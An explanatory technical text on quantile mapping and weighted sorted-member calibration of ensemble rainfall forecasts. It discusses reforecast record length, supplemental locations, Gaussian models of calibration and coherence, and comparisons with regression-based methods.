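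The loss can be greatest when the extra data come from other places. If the average correlation between 50 places is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 8.5 independent places, so the 9,000 values in the European design are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones. The 90 values expected above the 99th percentile would then be equivalent to about 15. With the same average correlation, adding more places could never provide more information than ten independent places.

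The true correlations vary with place, season and amount, so these figures are only illustrative. A direct check is to leave out a whole year and see how far the CDF moves, as Hamill, Stovern and Smith did at Ithaca. Leaving out single days would make the CDF look steadier than it is, because neighbouring days from the same storm would remain in the sample.

### Supplemental locations

A forecaster who has only 60 days of data cannot get more days, but can add data from other grid points. Hamill and colleagues (2017) chose these supplemental locations by giving each candidate a penalty, which was a weighted sum of three differences from the target point:

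- the difference in rainfall climatology, taken from analyses for 2002–2015
- the difference in terrain, including its height and the direction it faces
- the distance between the two points

The designers chose supplemental locations one at a time, each time taking the candidate with the lowest penalty that was at least a minimum distance from the target and from the locations already chosen. The spacing was meant to reduce the overlap in weather between samples. Every grid point got at least 50 supplemental locations, and those with many good matches, typically in flat, dry areas, got up to 100. The designers repeated the selection for each calendar month.

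For April, most of the supplemental locations chosen for Portland, Oregon, and Omaha, Nebraska, had a 95th percentile of daily rainfall similar to that of the city itself. Gascón and colleagues followed the same approach in Europe. Their map for Madrid in June shows supplemental locations with a similar fraction of dry days and similar gamma parameters.

The places do not need to have the same rainfall for the pooled mapping to be correct, but the model's bias has to be the same. Suppose that the correct mapping at every place turns a forecast f into the amount T(f). At place k, the share of forecasts at or below f then equals the share of analyses at or below T(f):

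F_f,k(f) = F_o,k(T(f))

Averaging both sides over all the places keeps them equal, so the pooled CDFs also map f to T(f), even if some places are much wetter than others.

If the bias differs between places, the pooled mapping is a compromise. Most of the heavy forecasts in the pool come from its wettest places, so those places largely determine the correction for heavy rain. Pooling only places with similar rainfall climatologies limits this problem. Similar climatologies are also indirect evidence of similar biases if bias is related to terrain and climatology, as Hamill and colleagues (2017) assumed.

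Pooling replaces some random error with a systematic one. Return to the point with a true 99th percentile of 27.2 mm, and suppose that its supplemental locations are less exposed to wet winds, so the pooled 99th percentile is 4 mm too low. Suppose also that the 50 locations are worth 8.5 independent ones. The total error is √(systematic error² + random error²), and for the analysed 99th percentile it comes to:

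| Data used | 60 days | 18 years × 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| The point's own data | 10.3 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Data pooled from 50 locations | 5.3 mm | 4.1 mm |

Pooling halves the error when the record is short but doubles it when the record is long. With 18 years of data, the random error at a single point is already small, so adding data from other points mostly adds the 4 mm bias. On a map, this bias would appear as blurring, with ridges too dry and valleys too wet.

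Experience in the United States fits this pattern. Hamill and colleagues (2017) cite earlier work in which 20 supplemental locations improved skill even with reforecasts, especially for higher amounts. Another earlier study, using logistic regression, found that probability maps had spurious small-scale variations without the extra data. But Hamill, Stovern and Smith report, citing a colleague's personal communication, that supplemental locations reduced terrain-related detail in the western United States. They stopped using them once they had the long record. In the second part of the 2023 study, Stovern, Hamill and Smith tested the new procedure against the raw ensemble but not against the 60-day version, so the scores don't measure how much the longer record added.

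Adding data from supplemental locations cannot make up for an unusual two months. During a widespread drought, most of those locations may be dry too, and the pooled CDFs will differ from those of a multi-decade record. Hamill and colleagues (2017) warn that the mapping is suspect whenever today's weather is unlike anything in the area over the previous 60 days.

### Choosing the season

A mapping trained on a trailing window can lag behind the seasons. At Ithaca, the mapping turns a 10 mm forecast into about 5 mm in August and 8 mm in October. Suppose this corrected value rises steadily by 1.5 mm a month from mid-August to mid-October. Because the midpoint of a trailing 60-day window is 30 days in the past, a mapping trained on that window would give roughly the mid-September value in mid-October, which is 6.5 mm, or 1.5 mm too low.

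The lag grows with lead time, because a forecast can enter the training set only after its outcome is known. For a ten-day forecast, the most recent usable pair is from at least ten days before the target day, so the midpoint of the window is about 40 days before that day. The corrected value would then be about 6 mm.

Lengthening the window makes the lag worse. With a 120-day window, the midpoint for a short-range forecast is 60 days back and the corrected value is 5 mm, 3 mm too low. This doubles the systematic error but reduces the random error by only 29%. Ideally, Hamill and colleagues (2017) would have added data from the same season in the previous year, provided the model hadn't changed. The storage limit and the difficulty of writing code that selected a different training period for each model deterred them.

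A record of many years removes the lag, because the window can extend on both sides of the target date. Hamill, Stovern and Smith use data from September, October and November of every year to calibrate October forecasts. If the bias changes steadily over those months, the effects of the September and November data roughly cancel. They don't fully cancel when the bias changes abruptly, for example at the start of a rainy season.

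The best window width depends on the purpose. ECMWF ran reforecasts twice a week until November 2024. Under that schedule, it built two versions of its model climate, the distribution it uses to judge how unusual a forecast is. According to ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate*, the version for shorter ranges used nine start dates over five weeks to estimate the extremes well. With 20 years and 11 members, that gave 1,980 values. The version for longer ranges used three dates over one week, or 660 values, because following the seasonal cycle was the priority. Before 2015, the model climate had only 500 values and was more prone to sampling error.

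The time of day matters too, because models often produce showers too early or too late. The American reforecasts start only at 00:00 UTC, while the live ensemble also starts at 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00. To correct hours 6 to 12 of a 12:00 forecast, Hamill, Stovern and Smith propose using the CDF for hours 18 to 24 of the 00:00 reforecasts. Both periods run from 18:00 to 24:00 UTC, but the reforecast's lead time is 12 hours longer. They accept that mismatch to avoid running reforecasts four times a day.

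### Reforecast designs and their cost

A long record has to come from a model close to the live one, but no version stays in use for long. ECMWF's sub-seasonal system forecasts up to 46 days ahead, and its *Detailed model description* lists 13 versions between January 2015 and May 2026. The longest any version stayed in use was about 20 months, so an archive of live forecasts from a single version would include any given month at most twice.

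ECMWF avoids this by producing reforecasts alongside its live forecasts. For each scheduled calendar date, it runs the current model from that date in each of the past 20 years, so reforecasts made after an upgrade use the new version. The schedule changed in November 2024, as Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues describe in *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*. Medium-range reforecasts, which run to 15 days, used to start every Monday and Thursday. They now start every fourth day from the 1st to the 29th of each month. Sub-seasonal reforecasts start on every odd day of the month. Both sets skip 29 February and have 11 members.

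The medium-range schedule has 95 start dates a year. With 20 past years and 11 members, that makes 20,900 reforecasts of 15 days each, at the same resolution as the live ensemble. That many runs would supply a 51-member ensemble once a day for about 410 days, so the reforecasts take more computing than a year of live forecasts run once a day. ECMWF has to keep producing reforecasts for as long as it keeps changing the model.

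Roberts and colleagues give several reasons for the new schedule. More frequent sub-seasonal reforecasts help with calibration, and fixed dates make it easier to compare reforecasts produced in different years. The medium-range and sub-seasonal sets now share start dates too, so researchers can compare the two resolutions or combine them into one calibrated product. The change makes little difference to medium-range quantile mapping, because nine neighbouring start dates still supply 180 values per member over 20 years, although they now span 32 days instead of about 28.

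NOAA produces one large set of reforecasts for each major version of its ensemble. *GEFSv12 reforecast dataset for supporting subseasonal and hydrometeorological applications* (Guan et al., 2022) describes the set for version 12, which covers 1989 to 2019. Most days have five members that run to 16 days, but Wednesdays have 11 that run to 35 days. A fixed set is available in full from the start, but it goes out of date when the model changes.

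NOAA adopted version 12 in September 2020 and was still preparing version 13 five years later. According to slides from NOAA (2025), the new version will follow an upgrade to the agency's main global model. Its reforecasts will use the same updated model as the live ensemble, which the slides describe as crucial for calibration. Reforecasts made with an earlier prototype would have contained biases that later fixes removed.

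Chen and colleagues say that stable quantile estimates for sub-seasonal ensembles commonly require about 20 years of multi-member reforecasts, and that operational systems change every one to two years. They describe the need to produce these reforecasts repeatedly as a reason to look for alternatives.

Apart from the American ensemble, the models in the National Blend have no daily reforecasts of their own, so Stovern and colleagues expected them to keep using 60 days of data and supplemental locations.

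### Differences between reforecasts and live forecasts

Reforecasts made with the right version of the model can still differ from live forecasts. The most visible difference is ensemble size, but this does little harm when the mapping corrects members one at a time, because the forecast CDF describes a single member. If the members are interchangeable, that CDF is the same whether the ensemble has five members or 31.

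This isn't true of the ensemble mean. If one member's rainfall has variance σ² and any two members have correlation ρ, the mean of k members has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the ensemble mean is 0.60σ² for five members and 0.52σ² for 31, so the 31-member mean is less extreme on heavy-rain days. A CDF built from five-member means would give those days too low a percentile, and the mapping would assign them rainfall amounts that are too small.

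Starting conditions can also differ between live forecasts and reforecasts. In the system that Hamill, Stovern and Smith describe, the analysis used to start the live forecasts was made with a higher-resolution version of the model than the reanalysis used to start the reforecasts. If this difference made the live forecasts systematically wetter in the first day or two, their percentiles would be too high even though the forecast model was the same. The problem can also arise within a set of reforecasts. Guan and colleagues used one reanalysis for 1989–1999 and another for 2000–2019, and also changed how they generated the members' starting conditions.

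The 2023 tests applied the mapping to forecasts from December 2017 to November 2019, which had 31 members and operational starting conditions, like the live system. Although the CDFs came from the five-member reforecasts, the mapping made these forecasts more reliable for light and moderate rain. The test period overlapped with the training period, which could have made the results look slightly better than they should. Hamill, Stovern and Smith expected the overlap to have little effect, because leaving out any one year barely changed the CDFs at Ithaca.

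Small differences between the live and reforecast set-ups matter more at long range because, according to Magnusson's slides, monthly forecasts usually contain weak signals. If a typical signal is a 5% change in rainfall, a 3% difference caused by the starting conditions would hide much of it. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, the centre has used the same new ocean and sea-ice analysis system to start both its live forecasts and its reforecasts since May 2026, which avoids one such mismatch.

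### Changes in climate within the record

The climate can shift over twenty years. As with supplemental locations, if the correct mapping T is the same in every year, pooling the years gives T, even if the later years are wetter. The shift does not harm the mapping as long as the model reproduces it and the bias for a given forecast amount stays the same.

However, the forecast and analysis lists must cover the same years. Suppose a model has no bias, and rainfall is 10% heavier in the second half of a 30-year record. If the forecast CDF uses all 30 years but the analysed CDF uses only the last 15, the mapping will wrongly raise every forecast by about 5%. In the American case, reforecasts exist from 1989, but the high-resolution analyses begin in 2002, so Hamill, Stovern and Smith used reforecasts from 2002 onward. This gave them 18 years instead of 31.

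A fixed record also becomes outdated. The midpoint of 2002–2019 is the start of 2011, almost 16 years before a forecast made in December 2026. ECMWF's rolling 20-year period for that forecast would cover 2006 to 2025, so its midpoint would be about five years later. If heavy rain becomes more common, more live forecasts will exceed the range where the record has enough data to support the mapping. At the example point, a 10% rise in the mean wet amount would increase the share of days above the old 99th percentile from 1% to about 1.4%. The correction on those extra days would depend on very few past values or on an extrapolation rule.

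The bias may also vary with slow climate patterns such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Hamill and colleagues (2017) considered it impractical to estimate such effects from 60 days, which normally contain only one phase. A mapping built from a long record averages over several phases. Splitting the record into El Niño, La Niña (the corresponding cooling) and neutral years would give each phase its own correction. If the three groups were equal in size, each would have about 550 analyses from the 18-year design, with only five or six above the 99th percentile.

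## Why matching the climatology does not ensure a calibrated forecast

Longer records reduce the sampling error in the forecast and observed CDFs, but even perfect CDFs would not guarantee a calibrated forecast. Reliable probabilities also depend on how well the forecasts follow the weather from day to day. Quantile mapping does not account for this because it does not use the pairing of forecasts and outcomes.

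*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) gives an example. A mapping might replace every forecast of 4 mm per hour with 6 mm per hour, but the rain that follows such a forecast varies, so the correct forecast is a distribution of rain rates.

### A Gaussian model of the mapped ensemble

The size of the problem is easiest to calculate for normally distributed quantities. Suppose that mapping has already given every member the observed climatology, and measure all values from the long-term mean in units of the observed standard deviation. Each member and the observation then have mean 0 and variance 1. Two correlations describe the rest:

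- c, the correlation between any two members
- r, the correlation between a member and the observation

Mapping one normal distribution onto another only shifts and stretches the values, so c and r are the same before and after it.

In a large ensemble, the differences between members average out and the ensemble mean M has variance c. Its covariance with the observation Y is r, so its error has variance

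Var(Y − M) = 1 + c − 2r

The spread, meaning the variance of the members around their mean, is 1 − c. In a calibrated ensemble the observation behaves like one more member, so the error variance, 1 + c − 2r, must equal the spread. This requires c = r, so each member must be as strongly correlated with the observation as with the other members.

If c is larger than r, the mapped ensemble is overconfident. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the error variance is 0.6 but the spread is only 0.2. A range meant to contain the observation 90% of the time would contain it about 66% of the time. With r = 0.3, the error variance rises to 1.2 but the spread stays at 0.2, and the same range would contain the observation only half the time. If r is larger than c, the mapped ensemble is too wide.

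Rainfall is not normally distributed, but the condition c = r still applies if forecasters convert each amount to its percentile and then to the value at that percentile of a normal distribution, and if the converted values are jointly normal. Dry days all share one percentile, so they fit this scheme only roughly.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) uses the same model and includes a case where mapping works perfectly. Both correlations are 0.9, but the members vary twice as much as the observations. Before mapping, the spread is 0.4 and the error variance is about 1.0. The rank histogram, which counts where the observation falls among the sorted members, is U-shaped because the observation is too often outside their range. Mapping halves every member's distance from the climatological mean, which reduces both the spread and the error variance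 to 0.1, whereas most forecasters would conclude from the histogram that the ensemble needs more spread.

In another of their cases, the raw ensemble has a flat rank histogram even though its members have four times the observed variance. A flat histogram is usually taken as a sign of good calibration. Here c is 0.825 and r is 0.9, so the formulas above give an error variance of 0.025 and a spread of 0.175 after mapping, and the mapped ensemble would be far too wide. The raw histogram is therefore a poor guide to whether mapping will be enough. Dirkson and Buehner propose directly checking the difference in means, the difference in variances, and the difference between the two correlations, c and r. Mapping removes the first two differences and leaves the third unchanged.

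The third difference occurs in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined the Canadian ensemble's five-day forecasts of temperature about 1 km above the surface for two summer months. Over the south-eastern United States, the members mostly varied too much and c mostly exceeded r. These faults offset each other, so the rank histogram was nearly flat after the mean bias was subtracted. Quantile mapping would correct the variance and expose the overconfidence.

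### Coherence, or doing no worse than climatology

The same model shows when a mapped forecast is worth having at all. The CRPS of an ensemble is the average absolute difference between a member and the observation, minus half the average absolute difference between two members:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

A normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has an average absolute value of √(2v/π). The difference X − Y has variance 2(1 − r), and X − X′ has variance 2(1 − c). The mean CRPS of a large mapped ensemble is therefore

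(2√(1 − r) − √(1 − c)) / √π

A forecast that always gives the climatological distribution scores 1/√π, or 0.564. The best use of the ensemble mean is a regression that predicts a normal distribution with mean (r/c)M and variance 1 − r²/c. If its coefficients are known exactly, it scores

√(1 − r²/c) / √π

The table uses c = 0.8 throughout. Its last two columns give the chance of a value in the top tenth of the climatology on a day when the ensemble mean is 1.5 standard deviations above normal.

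| r | CRPS, mapped | CRPS, ideal regression | CRPS, climatology | Forecast chance, mapped | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.564 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.461 | 0.418 | 0.564 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.692 | 0.532 | 0.564 | 69% | 22% |
| 0 | 0.876 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 69% | 10% |

The mapped forecast is 69% in every row because the mapping does not use r. At r = 0.6, the mapped forecast is still 18% better than climatology, compared with 26% for the regression. At r = 0.3, the mapped forecast is 23% worse than climatology, while the regression is 6% better.

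As r falls to zero, the regression's mean returns to normal and its variance grows to 1, so it turns into the climatological forecast. Zhao, Schepen and colleagues (2017), in *Should we use quantile mapping to post-process seasonal GCM precipitation forecasts?*, call this property coherence: a post-processed forecast should be at least as skilful as climatology. They regard it as a precondition for economic value, since anyone can use the climatology for free. In the Gaussian model, mapping is coherent only if

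r ≥ 1 − ((1 + √(1 − c)) / 2)²

The threshold is r = 0.48 for c = 0.8. It falls to 0.16 for c = 0.3 and rises towards 0.75 as the members become identical (c approaches 1). The threshold is lower when the members disagree widely because the errors of such an ensemble are less harmful.

A forecast can keep the right climatology and still improve on these scores. Member-by-member calibration rescales the ensemble mean and the members' deviations from it separately. For a large ensemble, the factor for the mean is r/c and the factor for the deviations is √((1 − r²/c)/(1 − c)). With c = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the mean shrinks to 0.375 of its value and the deviations roughly double. Each member's variance is still 1, but the CRPS is 0.532 instead of 0.692. Older versions of this method assumed an unlimited number of members. Roberts and Leutbecher's *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration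 of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) derives factors that also work for small ensembles.

### Monthly rainfall in Australia

Zhao and colleagues tested quantile mapping on forecasts that often correlate weakly with outcomes. They used monthly rainfall forecasts for 1981 to 2011 from POAMA, an Australian seasonal forecasting model, for 122 grid cells covering the country. Each forecast had 33 members. For each year, they trained the correction on the other 30 years and then applied it to that year. Those 30 years contain 990 member forecasts but only 30 observed totals for each grid cell and calendar month.

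Quantile mapping has been compared with Bayesian joint probability modelling (BJP), which learns from pairs of past forecasts and observations. BJP first transforms the forecasts and the observed rainfall so that both are roughly normal. It then fits a joint normal distribution, defined by two means, two standard deviations and one correlation, to the past pairs of ensemble mean and observed total. In this fit, BJP treats a dry month as a value known only to lie at or below the transformed zero. To make a forecast, it draws a new ensemble from the distribution of rainfall conditional on today's ensemble mean. This is the same regression as in the Gaussian model, applied to transformed rainfall.

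The Bayesian part of BJP accounts for the uncertainty caused by a short record. With only thirty pairs, the estimated correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.2 if the true correlation is zero. BJP therefore draws many sets of parameters, in proportion to how plausible they are given the data, and generates forecasts from all of them. This makes the final distribution wider to reflect the uncertainty about the parameters.

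Mapping removed the bias almost completely, but histograms of the observation's position within the mapped forecasts were still U-shaped, showing that the ensembles remained overconfident. In grid cells and months where the raw forecasts had no significant positive correlation with the observed rainfall, mapped forecasts tended to do worse than climatology. According to the abstract of *How Suitable is Quantile Mapping For Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?*, even a significant positive correlation did not ensure reliability or coherence. BJP's forecasts were unbiased, reliable and coherent. Zhao and colleagues accept that its benefits must be weighed against its complexity, but they caution against mapping for GCM precipitation forecasts in general.

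The results come from one model and one country, so the size of the loss will differ elsewhere, but the cause will be the same because it follows from the formula. For a forecast with r = 0, the Gaussian model gives a CRPS that is worse than climatology by the fraction 1 − √(1 − c), which is 11% for c = 0.2 and 55% for c = 0.8. Mapping is therefore least suitable for seasonal ensembles whose members agree strongly with each other but not with the observations.

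### Variance inflation

Quantile mapping has the same underlying flaw as inflation, a practice from the 1950s. Forecasters had noticed that regression forecasts predicted extremes less often than they occurred, so some stretched the forecasts until their variance equalled the observed variance. With a single standardised forecast X, regression predicts rX, where r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, while inflation predicts X. If the forecasts and observations are both normally distributed, quantile mapping also predicts X, so it is equivalent to inflation in this case.

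The mean squared error is 1 − r² for the regression and 2(1 − r) for the inflated forecast. The difference is (1 − r)², so inflation reduces accuracy unless the forecast is perfect. For the mean of a large mapped ensemble, the corresponding increase in error is (c − r)²/c, which is zero when c = r.

Maraun measured the effect on forecasts of extremes in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (2014). For each correlation, he used 100,000 simulated pairs to predict whether the outcome would exceed its 95th percentile. The table gives Brier skill scores relative to climatology.

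| Correlation | Regression mean as a yes-or-no forecast | Inflated forecast | Full regression distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation was meant to improve forecasts of extremes, but it made them worse because it predicted too many that did not happen. The full distribution was best in every row. It gives extremes a probability without specifying the days on which they will occur.

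Maraun's original concern, in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (2013), was downscaling. A grid-box average cannot determine the rain at one gauge, since showers hit some places in the box and miss others. Maraun argued that quantile mapping treats all of this local variation as though the grid-box value explained it.

He took daily rainfall from a regional climate model for one 25 km grid box in Germany's Harz Mountains and mapped it to 20 rain gauges inside the box. At each gauge, the mapped rainfall had exactly the observed distribution, because he tested the mapping on its own training data. In the observations, one gauge could have heavy rain while another stayed dry, but after mapping, all 20 were wet or dry almost in unison. A hilltop gauge that was wetter than a valley gauge on average was now wetter on every rainy day. As a result, the mapped rainfall averaged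 over the box had too many dry days, and its extremes were roughly 30% too high.

A simple calculation gives an error of similar size. If 20 gauges each have variance 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.6, their average has variance 0.62. If mapping makes them perfectly correlated, the variance of the average rises to 1 and its standard deviation is 27% too large. That error would carry over into a flood forecast for a small catchment.

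Downscaling by quantile mapping can also make a calibrated ensemble overconfident at a single point, even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose a perfect ensemble predicts the grid-box average with c = r = 0.8, and the box average explains 70% of the variance at a gauge. The correlation between a member and the gauge is 0.8 × √0.7 ≈ 0.67, but the mapped members still correlate at 0.8 with one another. The error variance is therefore 0.46, while the spread is only 0.2.

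Maraun proposes adding random local variation to the corrected value. He considers mapping acceptable when the observations have about the same resolution as the model, and less harmful for temperature, which varies more smoothly across space. G. Bürger defended inflation in a published comment, mainly in relation to long-term trends. That dispute matters more for climate projections than for forecasts, where it can be settled using the score table.

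### Later comparisons of seasonal forecasts

Mapping fared better in a broader test, at least relative to regression. *Bias adjustment and ensemble recalibration methods for seasonal forecasting* (Manzanas, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) applied six methods to winter and summer forecasts of temperature and rainfall over Europe and Southeast Asia from four seasonal systems. Quantile mapping and a simpler adjustment of the mean and variance ignore which forecast goes with which outcome, while the other four methods use that pairing. The main comparison used 12 ensemble members and 21 years, and again tested each year with the others as training data.

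All six methods removed the large biases and improved the CRPS by similar amounts. Manzanas and colleagues also used the ranked probability score, which adds up squared probability errors over three categories (below, near and above normal). They defined the categories separately for forecasts and observations, so a constant bias did not affect the score. The pair-based methods scored better than the raw forecasts in some regions, most clearly for winter temperature in Southeast Asia, because they improved reliability. Mapping and the mean-variance adjustment usually made the score slightly worse. In Europe, where forecasts had less skill, the mean-variance adjustment was generally the best choice.

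The design favoured mapping in two ways. Manzanas and colleagues showed scores only where the raw forecasts had a significant positive correlation with the outcome, which left out the places where Zhao and colleagues found the worst results. They also measured skill against the raw forecasts, so the scores do not show which methods beat climatology. The pair-based methods suffered from the short record. Extending it to 1982–2014 improved their scores noticeably, whereas raising the number of members from 12 to 51 made little difference.

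The follow-up, *Statistical adjustment, calibration and downscaling of seasonal forecasts* (2020), used the longer record for winter in Southeast Asia. Removing the bias improved the CRPS, but otherwise neither mapping nor a linear regression beat the raw forecasts, and the regression lost more skill, especially in correlation. Manzanas and colleagues recommended bias adjustment, including mapping, as a safe choice for users who cannot test more complex methods carefully.

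Part of the regression's loss in correlation may come from the test itself. Where the ensemble has no skill, a regression forecast is close to the average of the training years. Leaving out a year that was 100 mm wetter than normal lowers the average of the 20 remaining years by 5 mm, and leaving out a dry year raises it. The forecasts then correlate negatively with the outcomes, although the errors this introduces are tiny. A forecaster who cares about probabilities should give more weight to the CRPS or the Brier score than to correlation.

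Researchers still use quantile mapping at these ranges. In *Comparison of Correction Methods for Seasonal Forecasts of Temperature over Central Europe*, Jefimow, Kulesza and colleagues (2026) trained it on ten years of data. In their preliminary results, a simple correction for the fall of temperature with height reproduced local patterns better than the mapping did. Ten years is a short record, and the finding concerns local detail more than calibration.

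*Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting* (2026) uses quantile mapping as a baseline for ECMWF's soil-moisture forecasts. It fits the mapping to 208 ensemble means and applies it unchanged to the 50 members. Because means vary less than members, the mapping does not give the members the right climatology. In the Gaussian model, it stretches them by 1/√c, which leaves them with variance 1/c instead of 1. For c = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the mean CRPS rises from 0.692 to 0.721, which makes the baseline slightly easier to beat.

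### Cases where mapping loses little

Zhao and colleagues found a few highly skilful cases in which mapping did slightly better than BJP. The error from estimating a regression can explain this. With 30 training pairs, uncertainty about the slope raises the error variance by about 1/30, and so the CRPS by about 1.7%. If c = 0.5 and r = 0.45, mapping scores only 0.6% worse than the ideal regression, so it would beat a regression whose slope was estimated from 30 pairs. If r fell to 0.3, mapping would be about 7% worse than the ideal, and the estimated regression would do clearly better.

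Regression does not work for climate projections, because the simulated days have no matching observations. A simulation of the 1990s that starts from arbitrary conditions has its own sequence of storms and droughts, so its 12 March 1995 has no connection with the real one. A regression on daily pairs would find a correlation near zero and return the climatological average every day. Mapping is better for a user who needs a realistic series of wet and dry days, subject to Maraun's warning about scale. Zhao and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for mapping comes from studies of climate projections, and that seasonal forecasts differ because each one has an observed outcome to compare it with.

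For forecasts of the next few days, past outcomes are available and the forecasts usually correlate much more strongly with them. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* cites earlier work in which mapping, combined with forecasts from several models, kept rainfall forecasts for Ethiopia more skilful than climatology out to nine days. Coherence is less of a concern for such forecasts, but calibration may still be poor. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.9, a mapped ensemble beats climatology by 59%, close to the 62% achieved by ideal regression. However, its error variance is 0.15 and its spread is 0.05, the same three-to-one mismatch as in the example with r = 0.6. Giving more weight to the outermost of the sorted members can correct part of this mismatch.

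## How weighting the sorted members changes the probabilities

The weighting step of weighted quantile mapping (QM+W) estimates the probability of each position in the sorted ensemble from how often past analyses fell nearest to the member in that position. This requires matching each past forecast with its own analysis, which quantile mapping alone does not do.

In the Gaussian model with c = 0.95 and r = 0.9, the observation lies nearest to the lowest of 51 mapped members about 12% of the time, and nearest to the highest equally often. Equal weighting gives each of these two members only 2%. Setting every member's weight to the frequency with which the observation lies nearest to it increases the spread from 0.05 to about 0.10, still less than the error variance of 0.15. The remaining gap comes from observations beyond the outermost members, where weighting cannot assign any probability.

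### From past forecasts to weights

Hamill and Scheuerer designed the procedure for the United States, and Gascón and colleagues adapted it to European reforecasts. The European version works as follows:

1. Take one year of reforecasts and map each of the 11 members, using CDFs from the other 19 years. Repeat this for all 20 years.
2. For each grid point and date, sort the 11 mapped members.
3. Find the member nearest to the analysed amount and note its rank.
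4. Add one to the count for that rank, in the histogram for that day's class of ensemble-mean rainfall.
5. Divide each count by the histogram's total, so that the weights add up to 1.

The result is a closest-member histogram. Step 1 leaves out the year because CDFs that included it would fit that year's analyses slightly too well, and the histogram would then understate the errors of live forecasts.

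The histogram counts how often the member at each rank is nearest to the analysis, but it doesn't record how near that member was. Suppose five mapped members forecast 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 mm. If the analysis is 2.2 mm, the nearest member is the one with 3 mm, so the count for rank 3 goes up by one. If the analysis is 40 mm, the count for rank 5 goes up by one, just as it would for 13 mm.

After 1,000 such cases, the counts for the five ranks might be 300, 200, 180, 170 and 150. The weights are then 0.30, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15. To get the probability of at least t mm, we add the weights of the members that reach it:

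P(rain ≥ t) = Σ w₍ᵢ₎, over all members with at least t mm

If today's members are again 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 mm, the probabilities change like this:

| Event | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1 mm | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| At least 5 mm | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At least 10 mm | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Weighting the sorted members does not change their forecast amounts. Shuffling the past analyses among the dates would not affect the quantile mapping, but it would change the histogram, because analyses from unrelated days would fall outside the members' range more often.

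On dry days, several members can tie for closest to the analysis. If the analysis and three of the five members are all zero, those three are equally close. Always choosing the lowest rank would give it too much weight, so Hamill, Stovern and Smith assign the count to one of the tied ranks at random. Ties cause the same problem in the related rank histogram, and *IRENE* (2026), which describes a short-range rain forecasting model for Italy, also breaks them at random.

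A Fortran routine by Hamill (2021) has a small error in how it handles ties. It draws a random whole number that is always smaller than the number of other tied members, so the highest of the tied ranks never gets a count. With three zeros, only ranks 1 and 2 can get one. The effect should be small in the American system, which has hundreds of sorted values at each point, but it would matter in an ensemble of five.

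Gascón and colleagues used separate histograms for three classes of ensemble-mean rainfall: light (0.01 to 2 mm), moderate (2 to 6 mm) and heavy (6 mm or more). They kept equal weights below 0.01 mm. Their paper defines the classes by the raw mean in one passage and by the mapped mean in another, while *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* defines them by the mapped mean.

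They pooled all the grid points to make the histograms. The European land area has 363,534 points, so one reforecast date in each of 20 years provides about 7.3 million cases, although neighbouring points share much of the same weather. Pooling relies on the assumption that the mapping has already removed errors specific to each location. This is plausible for biases in amount but less so for overconfidence, which depends on the correlations c and r and can vary from place to place even after a perfect mapping.

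### What the histogram's shape means

A U-shaped rank histogram usually means that the ensemble has too little spread. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a dome is usually interpreted as too much spread, and a triangle as forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

Closest-member histograms have similar shapes, but a calibrated ensemble gives a U-shaped one instead of a flat one. With five members, the observation is equally likely to fall in any of six slots. The lowest member is closest to all observations in the slot below it and roughly half of those in the slot above it, so it gets about 1.5/6, or 25%, of the counts. The highest member gets about the same, and each of the three others gets about 1/6, or 17%. With 51 members, the shares are about 2.9% for each outermost member and 1.9% for each of the others. Only a deeper U than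 this indicates overconfidence. Rainfall's skewed distribution lowers the highest member's share somewhat, because the gap below that member tends to be wide and observations in the gap are more often near its lower end.

Deeply U-shaped weights for the five members might be 0.30, 0.14, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.30. With the same forecast amounts, the chance of at least 0.1 mm would fall from 80% to 70%, and the chance of at least 10 mm would rise from 20% to 30%. U-shaped weights therefore lower high probabilities and raise low ones, which is the right correction for an overconfident forecast.

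In the European reforecasts for mid-July, the histogram for light rain was U-shaped even after mapping. For heavy rain, the lower ranks had the largest weights, so the weighting reduced the probability of heavy rain compared with equal weights.

The Gaussian model explains why members are too wet on heavy-rain days even after the mapping has matched their climatology to the analyses. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the expected observation is only r/c = 0.75 times the ensemble mean. When the mean is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, the observation averages 1.125 standard deviations above normal, well below most of the members. Of 51 members, the lowest would then be nearest the observation about 23% of the time and the highest only 4%.

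Weights learned only from such days would lower the forecast chance of a value in the top tenth of the climatology from 69% to about 42%, the true chance. The correction therefore needs separate classes based on the ensemble mean. A single histogram for all days would average the excess of low ranks on wet days with the excess of high ranks on dry days, leaving only the U shape. Broad classes lose part of the correction in the same way.

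Pooling locations can also produce a misleading U-shaped histogram. Suppose the members have the right spread everywhere but are too wet in half the region and too dry in the other half. The pooled histogram then has too many counts at both ends, so the weights widen every forecast instead of shifting the wet forecasts down and the dry ones up. This is a practical reason to apply quantile mapping at each location before pooling.

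The weights depend only on a member's rank and the day's class, so they do not change with the spread of today's members. If all five members forecast between 6 and 7 mm, the chance of at least 5 mm is 100% with any set of weights. Weights also cannot give any chance of 20 mm when the wettest member forecasts 12 mm. The American system therefore also dresses each member, replacing its single value with a small probability distribution.

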